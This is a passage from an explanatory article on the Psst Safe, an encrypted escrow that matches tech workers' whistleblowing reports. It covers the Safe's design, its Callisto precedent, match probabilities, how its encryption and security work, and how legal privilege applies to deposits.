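# The Psst Safe: an encrypted store that matches tech whistleblowers' reports

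## Why the Safe was built, and how the press has covered it

The Psst Safe lets people who work in the technology industry or in government record concerns about their employers online. Psst.org, a nonprofit with staff in the United States and Europe, runs it. The Safe operates only in English, but Psst accepts current and former tech workers from any country, according to AIWI's *Psst.org* listing in a directory of support for AI whistleblowers. A person who saves a concern can ask for a free lawyer at once or ask to hear from Psst only if somebody else raises a similar concern. Psst's staff look for similar concerns themselves. On 4 December 2026, Psst's *Safe* page still listed encrypted pattern recognition under "upcoming versions".

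Psst calls the arrangement an "information escrow", meaning that a third party holds information and releases it only when a set condition is met. Here the condition is that two or more deposits from different people match, by concerning the same organisation and a similar problem. Until then, Psst relies on encryption and legal privilege to keep deposits confidential. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient's key can unscramble it. Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer, made for the purpose of legal advice, from compelled disclosure.

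### The argument for collecting reports

Psst argues that the Safe is needed because a single employee may know very little. Its *About US* page compares contributions to pieces of a puzzle, such as one worrying line of code or the existence of a secret department. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer and co-founder of Psst, thinks the pieces are getting smaller. In *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), she traces this to Frances Haugen's 2021 leak of Facebook's internal research. In her view, tech companies responded by locking information down and watching their staff more closely. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, an article for the news site Semafor, also reported that companies increasingly split up information, so that one person has trouble seeing the whole of a potential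 harm.

Gibson's main example concerns Meta. She said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) that during the war in Gaza, three insiders each had part of the information about how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out. Gibson is the only source for this episode, and nobody can know whether the three accounts together would have made a publishable story. All three insiders had already spoken to someone, but nobody could see their accounts together. A shared store might have helped them even if it made speaking no safer.

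Part of the argument for the Safe is that other insiders never speak because of a first-mover problem, in which several people share a concern but each stays silent because the first to speak bears most of the risk. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who gave journalists the company records known as the Uber Files, told GIJN that he waited many months for colleagues to step forward before he did.

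Speaking out can harm a whistleblower's career for years. Yaël Eisenstat, once Facebook's head of election integrity, publicly accused the company in 2019 of profiting from propaganda. She then needed four years to find a job that matched the rigour of her old one, according to News Express' *She blew the whistle at Meta then her career fell apart*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use his case to show how little US law helps. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of law, but many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. California partly closed this gap in September 2025,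 when it extended protection to some employees of leading AI developers who report "catastrophic" risks.

Psst reasons that the first report is much easier to make if a worker can hand over a fragment that nobody will act on until a second person comes forward. More workers should then report, and a lawyer can put the fragments together because the reports are stored in one place.

How well matching works depends heavily on how many people use the store. Suppose five employees share a concern and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of depositing it. The chance that at least two do so is about 8 per cent. If each person's chance rises to four in ten, the chance of a match rises to about 66 per cent, roughly eight times as high. If few insiders have heard of the store, most deposits will wait without a match. Gibson told GIJN that Psst needs to make the matching feature better known.

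A match also doesn't remove the danger of going public afterwards, as TIME pointed out when the Safe opened. Gibson responds that groups tend to fare better than individuals. She cited former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while advertising the technology's ability to cut carbon emissions. She said Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information, so it could not go after one person. Psst was already representing that group when the Safe opened, so the case supports collective disclosure in general but is not evidence about the matching.

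The protection she describes also lasts only while the employer doesn't know who belongs to the group. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers at once. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'* (Wright, 2026). The three said their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported. Whatever the merits of that dispute, an employer that knows who the members of a group are can dismiss them all.

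### Where the escrow idea comes from

The general scheme is older than Psst. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012), a law review article, proposed an "allegation escrow", chiefly for sexual harassment. A victim lodges a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it confidential until a set number of other people have complained about the same person. If the agreement requires two more allegations, the intermediary holds the first two and forwards all three when the third arrives.

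The victim has less to fear from such a complaint because the authorities will see it only together with others. She also cannot tell whether her complaint is the first or the one that triggers the release, which Ayres and Unkovic consider somewhat important. Once an accusation is public, investigators have to ask whether later accusers are copying it or reinterpreting their own experience because of it. People who describe the same conduct make one another more credible if they have not colluded and do not know of each other's accusations.

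Ayres and Unkovic acknowledged that escrows have drawbacks. Some deposits will never be matched and will stay locked permanently. An escrow may also attract people who would otherwise have complained directly, reducing the number of complaints investigated. For that reason, they wanted depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone. (Psst also lets people do this by offering them a lawyer immediately, and most of its early users chose that option.) They concluded that allegation escrows are most likely to be valuable where truthful reports are scarce and more than one person probably knows about the wrongdoing.

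They suggested whistleblowing against companies and governments as one use, and a secretive technology company seems a fair candidate. Psst says one reason for the Safe is that companies split up information among their staff. But this also makes the Safe's task harder, because the more finely a company divides what its staff know, the fewer people can report the same thing.

### Callisto, the working model

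Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto Vault, Gibson told GIJN. Callisto, a US nonprofit, built an online reporting service for survivors of sexual assault at universities. In its campus version, a student could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to the university, or enter the perpetrator's identity into a matching system. With matching, the university heard about the case only if another student named the same person.

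According to the figures people usually quote for Callisto, survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) gives these figures, which it took from Callisto. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* gives the first figure as six times.

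Self-selection limits what anyone can conclude from this. A survivor who seeks out a reporting website is probably already more likely to report than one who does not, so some of the difference between them would exist even if the website had no effect. Only 9.1 per cent of the undergraduates with access had ever visited the site. Self-selection could also explain the shorter delay, since people who look for a way to report soon after an assault will tend to report soon.

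The figures also cover the whole service, including the option of sending a record straight to the university, so they do not isolate the effect of matching. Callisto's numbers for matching itself are more modest. Students entered 30.1 per cent of completed records into the matching system, and about 10 per cent of the records in that system had matched another since 2015.

Callisto has more direct evidence for the first-mover problem. It surveyed more than 200 survivors of sexual assault at college, and most felt that reporting was not worth it unless they knew they were not the perpetrator's only victim (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018, *Callisto*). The survey recorded what survivors said about their willingness to report, not whether they reported, but it does concern the mechanism an escrow depends on.

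It isn't clear that any of this carries over to the workplace. Callisto can match reports mechanically because each one names a person. In the version Rajan and colleagues describe, the user identifies the perpetrator by an email address, mobile number or social media address, and software checks whether two entries agree. A concern about an employer has no such identifier beyond the employer's name. Two engineers may describe the same unsafe product in different words, or their reports may differ because each knows a different part of the story. Somebody has to judge whether such reports belong together.

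Two survivors who independently name the same man corroborate each other, but two employees who each know a different part of a story may fill gaps in each other's accounts without confirming them.

Callisto releases reports when two match. Arun and colleagues doubt that two is enough against an employer, who can fire people. They write that having one or two corroborators "may not be much better than being alone", and suggest that a threshold of 50, or even 500, could be more appropriate. That might suit a grievance shared across a whole workforce, but if only six people on one team know about a hazard, their reports would never be released under a threshold of 50.

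### Founding and launch

Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024. Gibson had run the whistleblower protection programme at the Signals Network, a nonprofit where Petras headed operations. Scorah had co-founded Lioness, an organisation that helped people publish first-person accounts in the public interest. Psst's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, lists a $400,000 grant from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and $16,000 from individuals. The founders declined to tell Columbia Journalism Review who the individual donors were.

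Under the proposal, a beta version was due in mid-December 2024 and a second version, with better authentication and automated pattern recognition, in early 2025. The Safe opened to depositors on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Its first version ran on Hush Line, an open-source tip line. The Safe does not yet have automated pattern recognition, although Psst has since worked on it with a lab at Harvard.

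In the same proposal, Psst called the Safe the "first and only independent attempt to collectivize information from insiders". That claim is hard to accept as written because of Callisto. Callisto's campus version depended on universities, whose officials received the matched reports, but by 2018 it had designed a service for other industries that sent them to outside lawyers. It now offers its Vault to anyone in the United States with an active university email address, whether or not they report to their institution. Those services deal with sexual misconduct by named individuals, so Psst's claim is more plausible if it means only that Psst was first to match insiders' concerns about what a technology company or a government agency is doing.

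### What the press has added

TIME covered the launch and interviewed Micah Lee, who knew the software as an engineer on Hush Line. He called the tool useful but acknowledged "security and usability tradeoffs". Columbia Journalism Review followed in February 2025 with an article for which it interviewed only the three founders. The article is the source of the Meta story. It also describes how Psst's team develops a promising account beyond a raw tip and then approaches a reporter who specialises in the subject.

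Jones's August 2025 article for Semafor added comments from an outsider, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. He spoke about the value of whistleblowers when AI systems are opaque and oversight is weak, but did not assess the Safe. Unlike the other articles, Jones's also raised the objection that companies still need internal channels good enough to deal with concerns before employees look elsewhere.

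GIJN's coverage went furthest because it tried the deposit process itself. It found that the site repeatedly warns people never to use a work device and suggests that they consider avoiding human resources hotlines. A planned option to store information and decide later was not yet operational. The test covered what a depositor sees, but not the encryption or the matching. The article's warmest endorsement came from MacGann, who said that Psst was already solving the first-mover problem. The article does not mention that he is a founding member of Psst's board.

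*Updates*, Psst's list of its coverage, includes two better-known outlets. WIRED profiled the "digital safe" under the headline "For Tech Whistleblowers, There's Safety in Numbers". The Washington Post included Psst in an article on former tech workers who accuse their employers of harming the public. News Express republished what appears to be the same article, with a credit to Yahoo News. That version quotes Gibson on how whistleblowers cope when their disclosures change little, and it does not mention the Safe.

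TIME, Columbia Journalism Review, Semafor and GIJN quote nobody who had made a deposit. This is unsurprising for a confidential service, but it makes the founders the main sources on how well the Safe works. GIJN's report that the matching had already connected at least one employee's concerns with a colleague's came from Gibson, who could not disclose the details.

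## How a deposit is made, matched and followed up

Suppose an engineer named Ruth tests software at an AI company. She learns that a customer-service chatbot failed a privacy test and that the company released it anyway. She doesn't know who overruled the result or whether anyone later fixed the fault. She has heard of the Safe and opens its website.

Psst first asks whether the visitor is using a computer, phone or network provided by her employer. If she is, the employer may already have logged her visit, so Psst advises her to leave, clear her browser's stored data and return on a personal device. Her own phone is no safer if it has work software on it, because the employer may be able to track her through that software. On the login page, Psst also recommends Tor Browser, which passes her connection through several relays to make the visit hard to trace to her.

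Ruth then has three options:

- Psst keeps her deposit encrypted unless it matches another one, at which point she can speak to a lawyer.
- Psst's legal team receives the deposit immediately, whether or not it matches anything.
- The Safe stores the deposit as a private, dated record, which she can use later if she decides to act.

By choosing either of the first two options, she also confirms that she wants legal advice, which is a condition of legal privilege. In February 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found that depositors made this choice before they saw the page for writing their account. In August 2026, Psst's introduction to the Safe put the writing before the choice.

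AIWI tells people who want a lawyer at once to describe their concern, explain what kind of support they want and leave a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or Proton Mail, an encrypted email service. They should not attach documents or include classified government information. Ruth can therefore describe the failed test, but she should not upload the results. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a separate tip page, also warns workers not to take confidential material from their workplace before talking to a lawyer.

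Psst turns some cases away. The Safe does not accept document dumps, according to AIWI's *Psst*, a 2025 profile of the organisation. Psst is also a poor fit for disputes that affect only one employee, although it will help that person find a specialist lawyer. Government workers can use the Safe, but not for concerns that involve classified information.

### Does the private record work?

It is unclear whether depositors can use the third option, the private archive, yet. In February 2025, a few weeks after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review described it as available. Nine months later, GIJN reported that it was still only planned. Psst listed it on the Safe's front page in August 2026, but on 4 December 2026 the description of the Safe on Psst's main website mentioned only the other two options.

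The front page is weak evidence that the archive works. If Columbia Journalism Review's earlier description was right, Psst's terms for the Safe already included the option when GIJN found that it was not operational. Unlike a tip line, a private archive also needs a way for the depositor to get the record back. A worker whose main aim is to keep a dated record should ask Psst whether the feature works before relying on it.

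### How the lawyers find a match

Ruth decides to wait for a match. She can tag her deposit with her employer, her department and the type of concern. In the version TIME described at launch, depositors picked such details from drop-down boxes. The tags are optional, but Psst's lawyers use them to look for matches, so an untagged deposit would be hard to match.

Two months later Tom, who handles customer data at the same company, notices that the chatbot has been showing customers one another's addresses. He makes a deposit and also chooses to wait. He and Ruth have both tagged their concerns as "privacy".

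Under the Safe's terms, the matching then works as follows:

1. A member of the legal team compares the tags and sees that both deposits concern privacy at the same company.
2. A lawyer decrypts the two deposits and reads them to check whether they really describe a similar problem.
3. If they do, the lawyer contacts Ruth and Tom separately to discuss their legal options.

Neither of them learns the other's name or what the other reported.

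The second step takes judgement because Ruth knows about a failed test and Tom knows about leaked addresses. The lawyer has to decide whether the test could have detected the fault that Tom saw.

Few people are available to do this work. In June 2026, Psst listed three legal staff on its website: Gibson, one staff attorney and a law student on a summer fellowship. It was also recruiting an unpaid legal fellow for the coming year, whose duties would include answering first requests for help and managing the Safe. A team this small can probably read every apparent match among a few dozen deposits, but it would struggle with thousands.

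### What a depositor agrees to

Psst's descriptions of the Safe differ on whether a lawyer can read a deposit before asking the depositor. Under the Safe's terms, depositors who proceed consent to the matching process, which includes decrypting deposits to confirm a match. Ruth has therefore consented in advance, and a lawyer can open her deposit without asking her again.

On its home page, however, Psst tells workers that if their information has a match, they "can choose to have it de-encrypted" and sent to the legal team. In a directory listing last changed in July 2026, Psst also tells depositors that they control "whether anyone sees your deposit". Both statements suggest that Ruth would hear about the match first and then decide whether a lawyer could read her deposit.

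The Safe's terms do not support that, and they are the better guide because they set out the procedure in detail and depositors have to accept them. Ruth controls whether her deposit enters the matching process, but once it has, a lawyer may read it as soon as the tags appear to match.

TIME reported that Psst can put two people together to discuss their concerns if both consent. This is compatible with the terms if the consent is for the later step of introducing the depositors to each other. AIWI's 2025 profile is also compatible with the terms, since it describes lawyers contacting depositors only after a match and then asking whether they want advice on acting together.

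The discrepancy matters most when deposits share a tag but raise different concerns. Suppose a third employee tags a complaint about the company's monitoring of staff emails as "privacy". A lawyer might open that deposit and Ruth's and find them unrelated. Ruth asked Psst to leave her account sealed unless somebody raised a similar concern, yet a lawyer has now read it. The harm may be small, because her employer has learned nothing and the lawyer must keep the contents confidential. But a depositor who had read only the home page would not expect this, and the terms leave open whether Psst would tell her.

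Ruth still decides what happens next. She can decline to speak to the lawyer, and Psst promises to keep her information confidential unless she chooses otherwise.

### After the lawyer makes contact

The version of the Safe built on Hush Line carries messages in only one direction, so the conversation has to continue elsewhere. Psst encourages depositors to leave a Signal contact or an encrypted email address. Ruth can stay anonymous as long as the lawyer has some way to reach her.

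If she had asked for a lawyer at the start, Psst would have aimed to reply within three business days. According to AIWI, people with urgent cases can message the legal team directly on Signal. The first consultation is free and can be anonymous. AIWI's 2025 profile listed Psst's lawyers as licensed in California, New York and Washington DC, so a depositor in another country may well need someone else to advise on local employment law. If Psst cannot help, it tries to refer people to a suitable lawyer or support organisation.

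Ruth and Tom may decide to talk to each other. Jones reported that Psst connects people with similar complaints so that they can take a stronger story to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator. Together, Ruth and Tom could show that the company had a warning before the chatbot exposed customers' addresses, which neither could show alone. But each would have to reveal something about themselves and rely on the other's discretion.

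Hush Line warns that US whistleblowers can, in some cases, lose legal protection by going to journalists first. This is a good reason to speak to a lawyer before a reporter, even for someone who is sure they want publicity. If Ruth and Tom choose the press, Psst may connect them with a reporter who is already investigating the company, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

A depositor may also end up in court, for example because the company fired her for raising the problem internally. Psst works with outside lawyers who take such cases for free or on contingency, so they are paid only if the client wins money. AIWI lists court fees, living expenses, security and mental health care among the costs Psst can cover. But Psst decides on each request separately, and AIWI described Psst's defence fund as small in an earlier profile, so Ruth could not count on it to replace a technology salary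 for long.

### How many people have used the Safe

The most detailed public figures come from Gibson's interview with GIJN. Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to the beta version of the Safe. Psst had found at least one match among the submissions.

If most of those 55 employees asked for a lawyer immediately, as most early users did, at most 27 were waiting for a match, and possibly far fewer. The figures therefore show more demand for free, confidential legal advice than for matching. They cannot show how many of the 55 would have stayed silent without the Safe, since some might have emailed Psst or gone to another organisation.

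Gibson hoped to receive a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year, with more people using the matching. When Psst (2026) appointed her executive director in February, it described expanding its collective model as part of her job. No 2026 usage figures appear to be public, so it is unclear whether she reached her target.

### Three well-known cases

On its website, Psst describes how it helped whistleblowers from Microsoft, WhatsApp and the wedding-planning company The Knot. These are its best-known cases, but the descriptions do not mention the Safe, and no public account of the cases shows that the Safe's matching played a part.

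The Microsoft case predates the Safe. Holly Alpine was one of the former employees Psst helped, and Karen Hao reported the story in The Atlantic.

The WhatsApp case began with Attaullah Baig, who says he was the messaging service's head of security. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. He had complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024 and to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that November, two months before the Safe opened. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that Meta fired him in February 2025 and that he sued in September. Meta disputes his claims and his job title.

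Gibson is one of Baig's lawyers, and Psst also helped Baig find an employment lawyer who would take the case at no personal cost to him. GIJN counts his disclosure among those Psst received in its first year, but doesn't say clearly whether it came through the Safe. Even if it did, the published accounts describe him getting legal help and don't suggest that he was waiting for a second depositor.

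The Knot is the closest of the three to what Psst wants the Safe to achieve. In *Wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*, Davidson, LaFera and Elley describe noticing that advertisements their clients had paid for were missing from the company's website. The three women worked in sales and did not know why this kept happening. In early 2017, junior colleagues in another department told them that managers had ordered staff to alter clients' contracts in the company's systems. Two of the women then contacted the whistleblower hotline and wrote to the board.

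The sales staff had seen the effects and the junior staff knew a cause, so their accounts were more useful together. But these employees found one another by talking at work. Lioness, Amber Scorah's earlier organisation, first published the essay as *Behind its pretty facade, wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*. PetaPixel's *The Knot ‘Swindles’ Advertisers and Mistreats Workers, Ex-Employees Say* (2023) had reported the allegations by July 2023, more than a year before Psst existed.

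Psst says it helped the three women with a later article in The New Yorker. The magazine spoke to more than 70 current and former employees for the article, and almost all asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to PetaPixel's *The Knot Accused of Selling ‘Fake’ Leads to Wedding Photographers* (2025). The company denies widespread misconduct. It says an outside law firm investigated the women's complaints and found the company's financial reporting accurate in all material respects, and that federal regulators took no enforcement action.

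### Why matches are rare

With so few deposits, the store would produce hardly any matches even if it worked perfectly, so the single reported match doesn't show that the service works poorly.

If there are n deposits, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose that each deposit belongs to one category, such as "privacy at Ruth's company". The chance that two random deposits both belong to a given category is that category's share of all deposits, squared. Adding up these squares for every category gives the chance that the two deposits match. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore:

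n(n − 1)/2 × the sum of the squared category shares

Here is an example with invented numbers. If 15 people each have a deposit waiting, and each deposit is equally likely to fall under any of 500 combinations of employer and issue, there are 105 possible pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 500 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 0.21. With 30 deposits there are 435 pairs, and the expected number is 0.87. Doubling the number of deposits roughly quadruples the expected number of matches and raises the chance of at least one match from about 19 per cent to about 59 per cent.

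Psst can improve these odds by comparing waiting deposits with those from people who asked for a lawyer immediately. The Safe's terms appear to allow this, since the promised match is with "other deposits" and isn't limited to people who are also waiting. Adding 40 such deposits to the 15 waiting would create 600 more pairs to compare and raise the expected number of matches for the people waiting from 0.21 to 1.41.

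Matches would also be more likely if deposits were concentrated at a few companies. Suppose half of all deposits fall evenly into ten of the 500 categories and the rest are spread evenly over the others. The expected number of matches among 15 waiting deposits is then about 2.7, nearly thirteen times as many as before. Psst might therefore find more matches by becoming well known at a handful of large companies than by attracting the same number of people from across the industry. Real deposits are probably somewhat concentrated already, because one scandal can worry many employees at once.

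Broader tags would also increase the number of apparent matches. If Psst merged the 500 categories into 50 of equal size, the expected number among the 15 waiting deposits would rise tenfold, to 2.1. Some of the additional matches would be real. Ruth might have tagged her concern as "product safety" while Tom chose "privacy", and narrow categories would have prevented their deposits from matching. Many of the others would be unrelated complaints about the same employer. A lawyer can tell the difference only by decrypting the deposits, so lawyers would also have to open more deposits that people had asked Psst to keep sealed until there was a match.

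## What encryption and legal privilege protect

Psst says that a deposit is encrypted, that the encryption is end-to-end, that the depositor can stay anonymous, and that legal privilege covers the contents. Encryption mainly keeps out eavesdroppers and intruders, while privilege matters when somebody goes to court. Even with all four protections, a lawyer at Psst has the technical means to open Ruth's deposit at any time, including before there is a match, so Ruth relies on Psst to follow its own terms.

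### How the encryption works

"Encrypted" is the weakest of the claims because a website's operators can read everything in an encrypted database if they keep the key on the same server. End-to-end encryption is stronger because the server never holds the key that decrypts messages.

Hush Line, the software on which Psst built the first version of the Safe, uses PGP, a long-established encryption system. In May 2026 Psst still had Hush Line's user directory and verified-account badges on the Safe's website, so Hush Line's documentation is probably still a fair guide to how the Safe works. Each recipient has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key, which unscrambles it. Hush Line tells new users that the sender's browser encrypts each message before sending it. With PGP, this works as follows:

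1. Ruth's browser gets the recipient's public key from the server.
2. The browser creates a random one-time key and encrypts her text with it.
3. It then encrypts the one-time key with the recipient's public key.
4. The server stores both encrypted items, but cannot read them.
5. The recipient uses the private key to recover the one-time key, and then the text.

TIME reported that a lawyer has access to the Safe's private key. Psst does not appear to have published how the lawyer stores the key or how many people can use it. These details matter because people tend to keep a PGP key for years, and anyone who stole it could open every stored deposit encrypted to it. Signal changes its keys constantly, so a stolen Signal key exposes much less.

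The tags are less secret than the deposits, because Psst's lawyers must be able to read them to compare them while the deposits are still sealed. Psst does not say whether the tags are also readable on the server. If they are, an intruder could learn that somebody in Ruth's department had reported a privacy problem, without opening her report. In a department of six people, that could be enough to prompt a search for the source.

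End-to-end encryption also requires JavaScript, the language websites use to run programs in a visitor's browser. Without it, Hush Line falls back to encrypting messages on the server, which briefly handles the readable text. If the Safe has kept this fallback, a depositor who chooses Tor Browser's strictest security setting for extra safety could lose end-to-end encryption, because that setting turns JavaScript off.

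### Employers and anonymity

Encryption can't protect Ruth from an employer whose software records her screen or keyboard, because the software captures her words before her browser encrypts them. The *Hush Line Threat Model*, from Science & Design, the nonprofit that develops Hush Line, assumes that the sender's computer is free of malware. Psst's warnings about work devices therefore address a risk that the encryption doesn't.

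If Ruth uses her own phone on the office network, her employer can't read the deposit but can see that the phone connected to Psst's website. Clearing the browser's data afterwards doesn't erase the network's logs. Tor would hide the website's address, but the company could probably tell that somebody was using Tor.

Ruth does not need to identify herself to use the Safe. According to Science & Design, Hush Line strips its access logs of IP addresses, which can help identify an internet connection. It doesn't require senders to give a name or email address. Psst's copy of Hush Line should do the same if it uses the standard settings.

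But Ruth may reveal her identity through what she writes. If only three people saw the failed privacy test, describing it narrows the search to them. The contact details she leaves may also identify her. Privacy Guides' *Hush Line review* points out that Signal and email accounts can remain tied to a person's identity without extensive precautions. GIJN reported that the vast majority of Psst's new clients wish to remain anonymous. They can do so only if they are careful about what they write and which account they leave.

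### Attacks on the server

End-to-end encryption works best against an intruder who copies the Safe's database. The intruder couldn't read messages that the browser had encrypted to a lawyer's public key. Hush Line also encrypts the database with a second key, but it keeps that key on the server, so the intruder may get it too.

Encryption protects less if the intruder changes the website. Ruth's browser downloads the encryption program from the server when she visits. An altered program could send the intruder a copy of her text before encrypting it, or replace the lawyer's public key with the intruder's own. Ruth probably wouldn't notice. The intruder still couldn't read older deposits, but could read new ones for as long as the altered program stayed in place. A dishonest server operator could do the same, and Science & Design assumes that whoever runs the server acts in good faith.

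TIME called the Safe "marginally more vulnerable to attack" than an app like Signal because the Safe's users rely on a website to deliver trustworthy code at each visit, while Signal's users install the program once and update it from time to time. Micah Lee, the Hush Line engineer who told TIME about the tool's security tradeoffs, also works with Psst on operations and security, according to AIWI. This gives Psst good expertise, but it means that the most informed public comment on the Safe's security came from someone who works with Psst.

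One advantage of using a browser is that a depositor can first write to the Safe without installing anything, and move to Signal later. Privacy Guides argues that asking a frightened source to set up a new Signal account is risky, because a mistake could reveal who they are.

Hush Line has since tried to make that move unnecessary. In August 2026, its *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* advertised end-to-end encrypted chat as well as tip lines. The Safe does not seem to have adopted the chat. Psst was still asking depositors for a Signal or encrypted email contact that month, and its 4 December description of the Safe did not mention chat.

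### What auditors have examined

The only published independent audit of Hush Line appears to be Subgraph's *Hush Line Findings Report* (2024). Subgraph, a Montreal security company, completed it in April 2024, nine months before the Safe opened. The company tested a small version that people could run on their own equipment and a managed service in which many organisations shared a server.

Subgraph read the source code of both versions and attacked a demonstration copy of the managed service. Its testers could not reach other users' data or the administrator functions, and they found no vulnerabilities in the software's database queries. They were more concerned about the shared server, where one successful attack might expose every organisation on it. They also warned that a future flaw in the database queries could let an attacker read the encryption key stored alongside the data.

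Hush Line's developers acted on the recommendations by offering separate servers to organisations that wanted them, switching to a simpler database, limiting how fast anyone could send requests and replacing the encryption library. An attacker who found a flaw in the new database's queries might still be able to read files on the server.

The audit offers limited reassurance about the Safe. Subgraph examined encryption libraries that ran on the server and wrote nothing about encryption in the browser, which Psst's claim of end-to-end encryption depends on. Subgraph also praised Hush Line's content security policy, the rules for which code a web page may run. Hush Line later fixed two vulnerabilities in that policy and related browser protections, according to Science & Design's *Hush Line Security Policy* (2025).

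Science & Design listed only one external review in that policy. No later audit seems to be public, and neither does any audit of Psst's own version. Hush Line's developers run automated tests for encryption and privacy faults when they change the code. Those tests can catch accidental mistakes, but they can't show whether Psst has set up its server properly or keeps its private key safe.

### If an employer goes to court

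Ruth's employer might not need to break in. TIME noted that an adversary could sue Psst to try to obtain the decryption key.

Callisto, the model for the Safe, prepared for this threat when it designed its 2018 service. Rajan and colleagues reason that a litigant generally cannot obtain encrypted information if nobody can decrypt it or if a privilege covers it. If a Callisto employee held a key, a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) would require the organisation to make that employee decrypt the data. Callisto therefore gave none of its staff a key to the names and accounts in its reports.

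Callisto gave keys to outside lawyers, who receive each report as a request for legal advice. The lawyers cannot open a report until another user names the same perpetrator, because it takes two matching reports to reconstruct the secret that unlocks them. Callisto relies on encryption to keep a report confidential until there is a match, and on legal privilege after that.

Psst relies on privilege from the start, because its own legal team can decrypt a deposit that has no match. That access matters more than whether the lawyers work inside or outside the organisation, since a nonprofit's lawyers can have clients of their own. If a judge ruled that privilege did not apply, Psst could not truthfully answer, as Callisto could, that nobody was able to open an unmatched report.

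Psst gives its lawyers this access because they have to read deposits to confirm a match. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes a workflow that would keep everyone from reading reports early, but the live Safe does not work that way.

A subpoena would not automatically give the employer Psst's files. Fucile's *Crossfire*, an article in Washington State's bar magazine, explains how lawyers should respond, drawing partly on American Bar Association guidance. The lawyer must try to notify the client and will ordinarily follow her wishes. A lawyer who can't reach the client should raise every reasonable objection, including privilege. A judge may read the material privately before ruling, and this doesn't waive the privilege. If the judge orders disclosure, the lawyer may comply but should reveal only what is necessary. Courts seldom allow an immediate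 appeal.

Psst could find this guidance awkward to follow because the Safe encrypts Ruth's contact details. To warn her about the subpoena, a lawyer might have to open information she had asked Psst to keep sealed. If she left no contact details, nobody could ask her what she wanted.

Privilege also protects what a client says more reliably than it protects her name. In *United States v. Blackman* (1995), a federal appeals court enforced a tax summons for the identities of clients who had paid a law firm large sums in cash. Psst can't hand over a name it never received, so anonymity helps even a depositor who trusts her lawyer completely.

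### Why depositors confirm that they want legal advice

Privilege depends on why someone contacts a lawyer. According to an evidence treatise that Fucile cites, privilege does not cover conversations with a lawyer acting as a business adviser, negotiator or friend. A depositor might be looking for a journalist or just want to confide in someone. By confirming that she wants legal advice, she creates evidence of her purpose before any dispute begins.

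Courts also look at what the lawyer and client actually did, so the confirmation can't settle the matter alone. Psst offers strategic and media advice as well as legal help. Discussing whether Ruth would break her confidentiality agreement by speaking to a reporter is legal advice, but discussing which newspaper would give the story more space may not be.

A deposit that nobody has read is the hardest to classify. *Barton v. US District Court* (2005) offers some support for treating it as privileged. People who believed that the antidepressant Paxil had harmed them filled in a questionnaire on a law firm's website, which included a statement that they were not forming a lawyer-client relationship. A trial judge ordered them to give their answers to the drug's manufacturer. A federal appeals court overturned the order under California law because the respondents had filled in the form hoping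 to get a lawyer.

Ruth's form is better than the one in *Barton* because the Safe's terms explicitly mention legal advice. Psst also has lawyers licensed in California. But the people in *Barton* wanted the firm to read their answers, while Ruth asked Psst to leave hers sealed unless somebody else came forward. An employer could argue that she was storing information and had not yet consulted anyone. Her purpose makes privilege likely, though the court in *Barton* did not decide this point.

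The private archive has a weaker claim to legal privilege. Depositors who choose it do not confirm that they want legal advice, and Psst describes it as a record that they share with nobody. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that existing papers do not become privileged just because a client gives them to a lawyer. The lawyer must hand over any that the client would have had to hand over.

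Suppose Ruth uses the Safe to keep a private diary of events, and her employer later sues her. Even if nobody at Psst can decrypt the diary, she can, and a court could order her to produce it. She would have a better argument that it is privileged if she had written it to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer or for a lawsuit she expected. Conversations with AI chatbots also feel private, but courts have already ordered people and companies to hand them over, according to The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*.

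Lawyer-client privilege does not cover what Ruth tells a journalist. She can still tell a reporter about the failed test without automatically giving up the privacy of her talks with Psst, because privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). For the same reason, her employer could question her about the test in court whether or not she had ever spoken to a lawyer.

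If Ruth sends the reporter her deposit, she probably gives up the privilege in that text. Under section 912 of California's Evidence Code, clients waive privilege when they freely disclose a significant part of a privileged communication or agree to someone else disclosing it. Such agreement matters here because Psst's staff help clients work with reporters. Before anyone at Psst passes on part of her deposit, Ruth should ask what privilege she would give up.

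### Governments that ignore the rules

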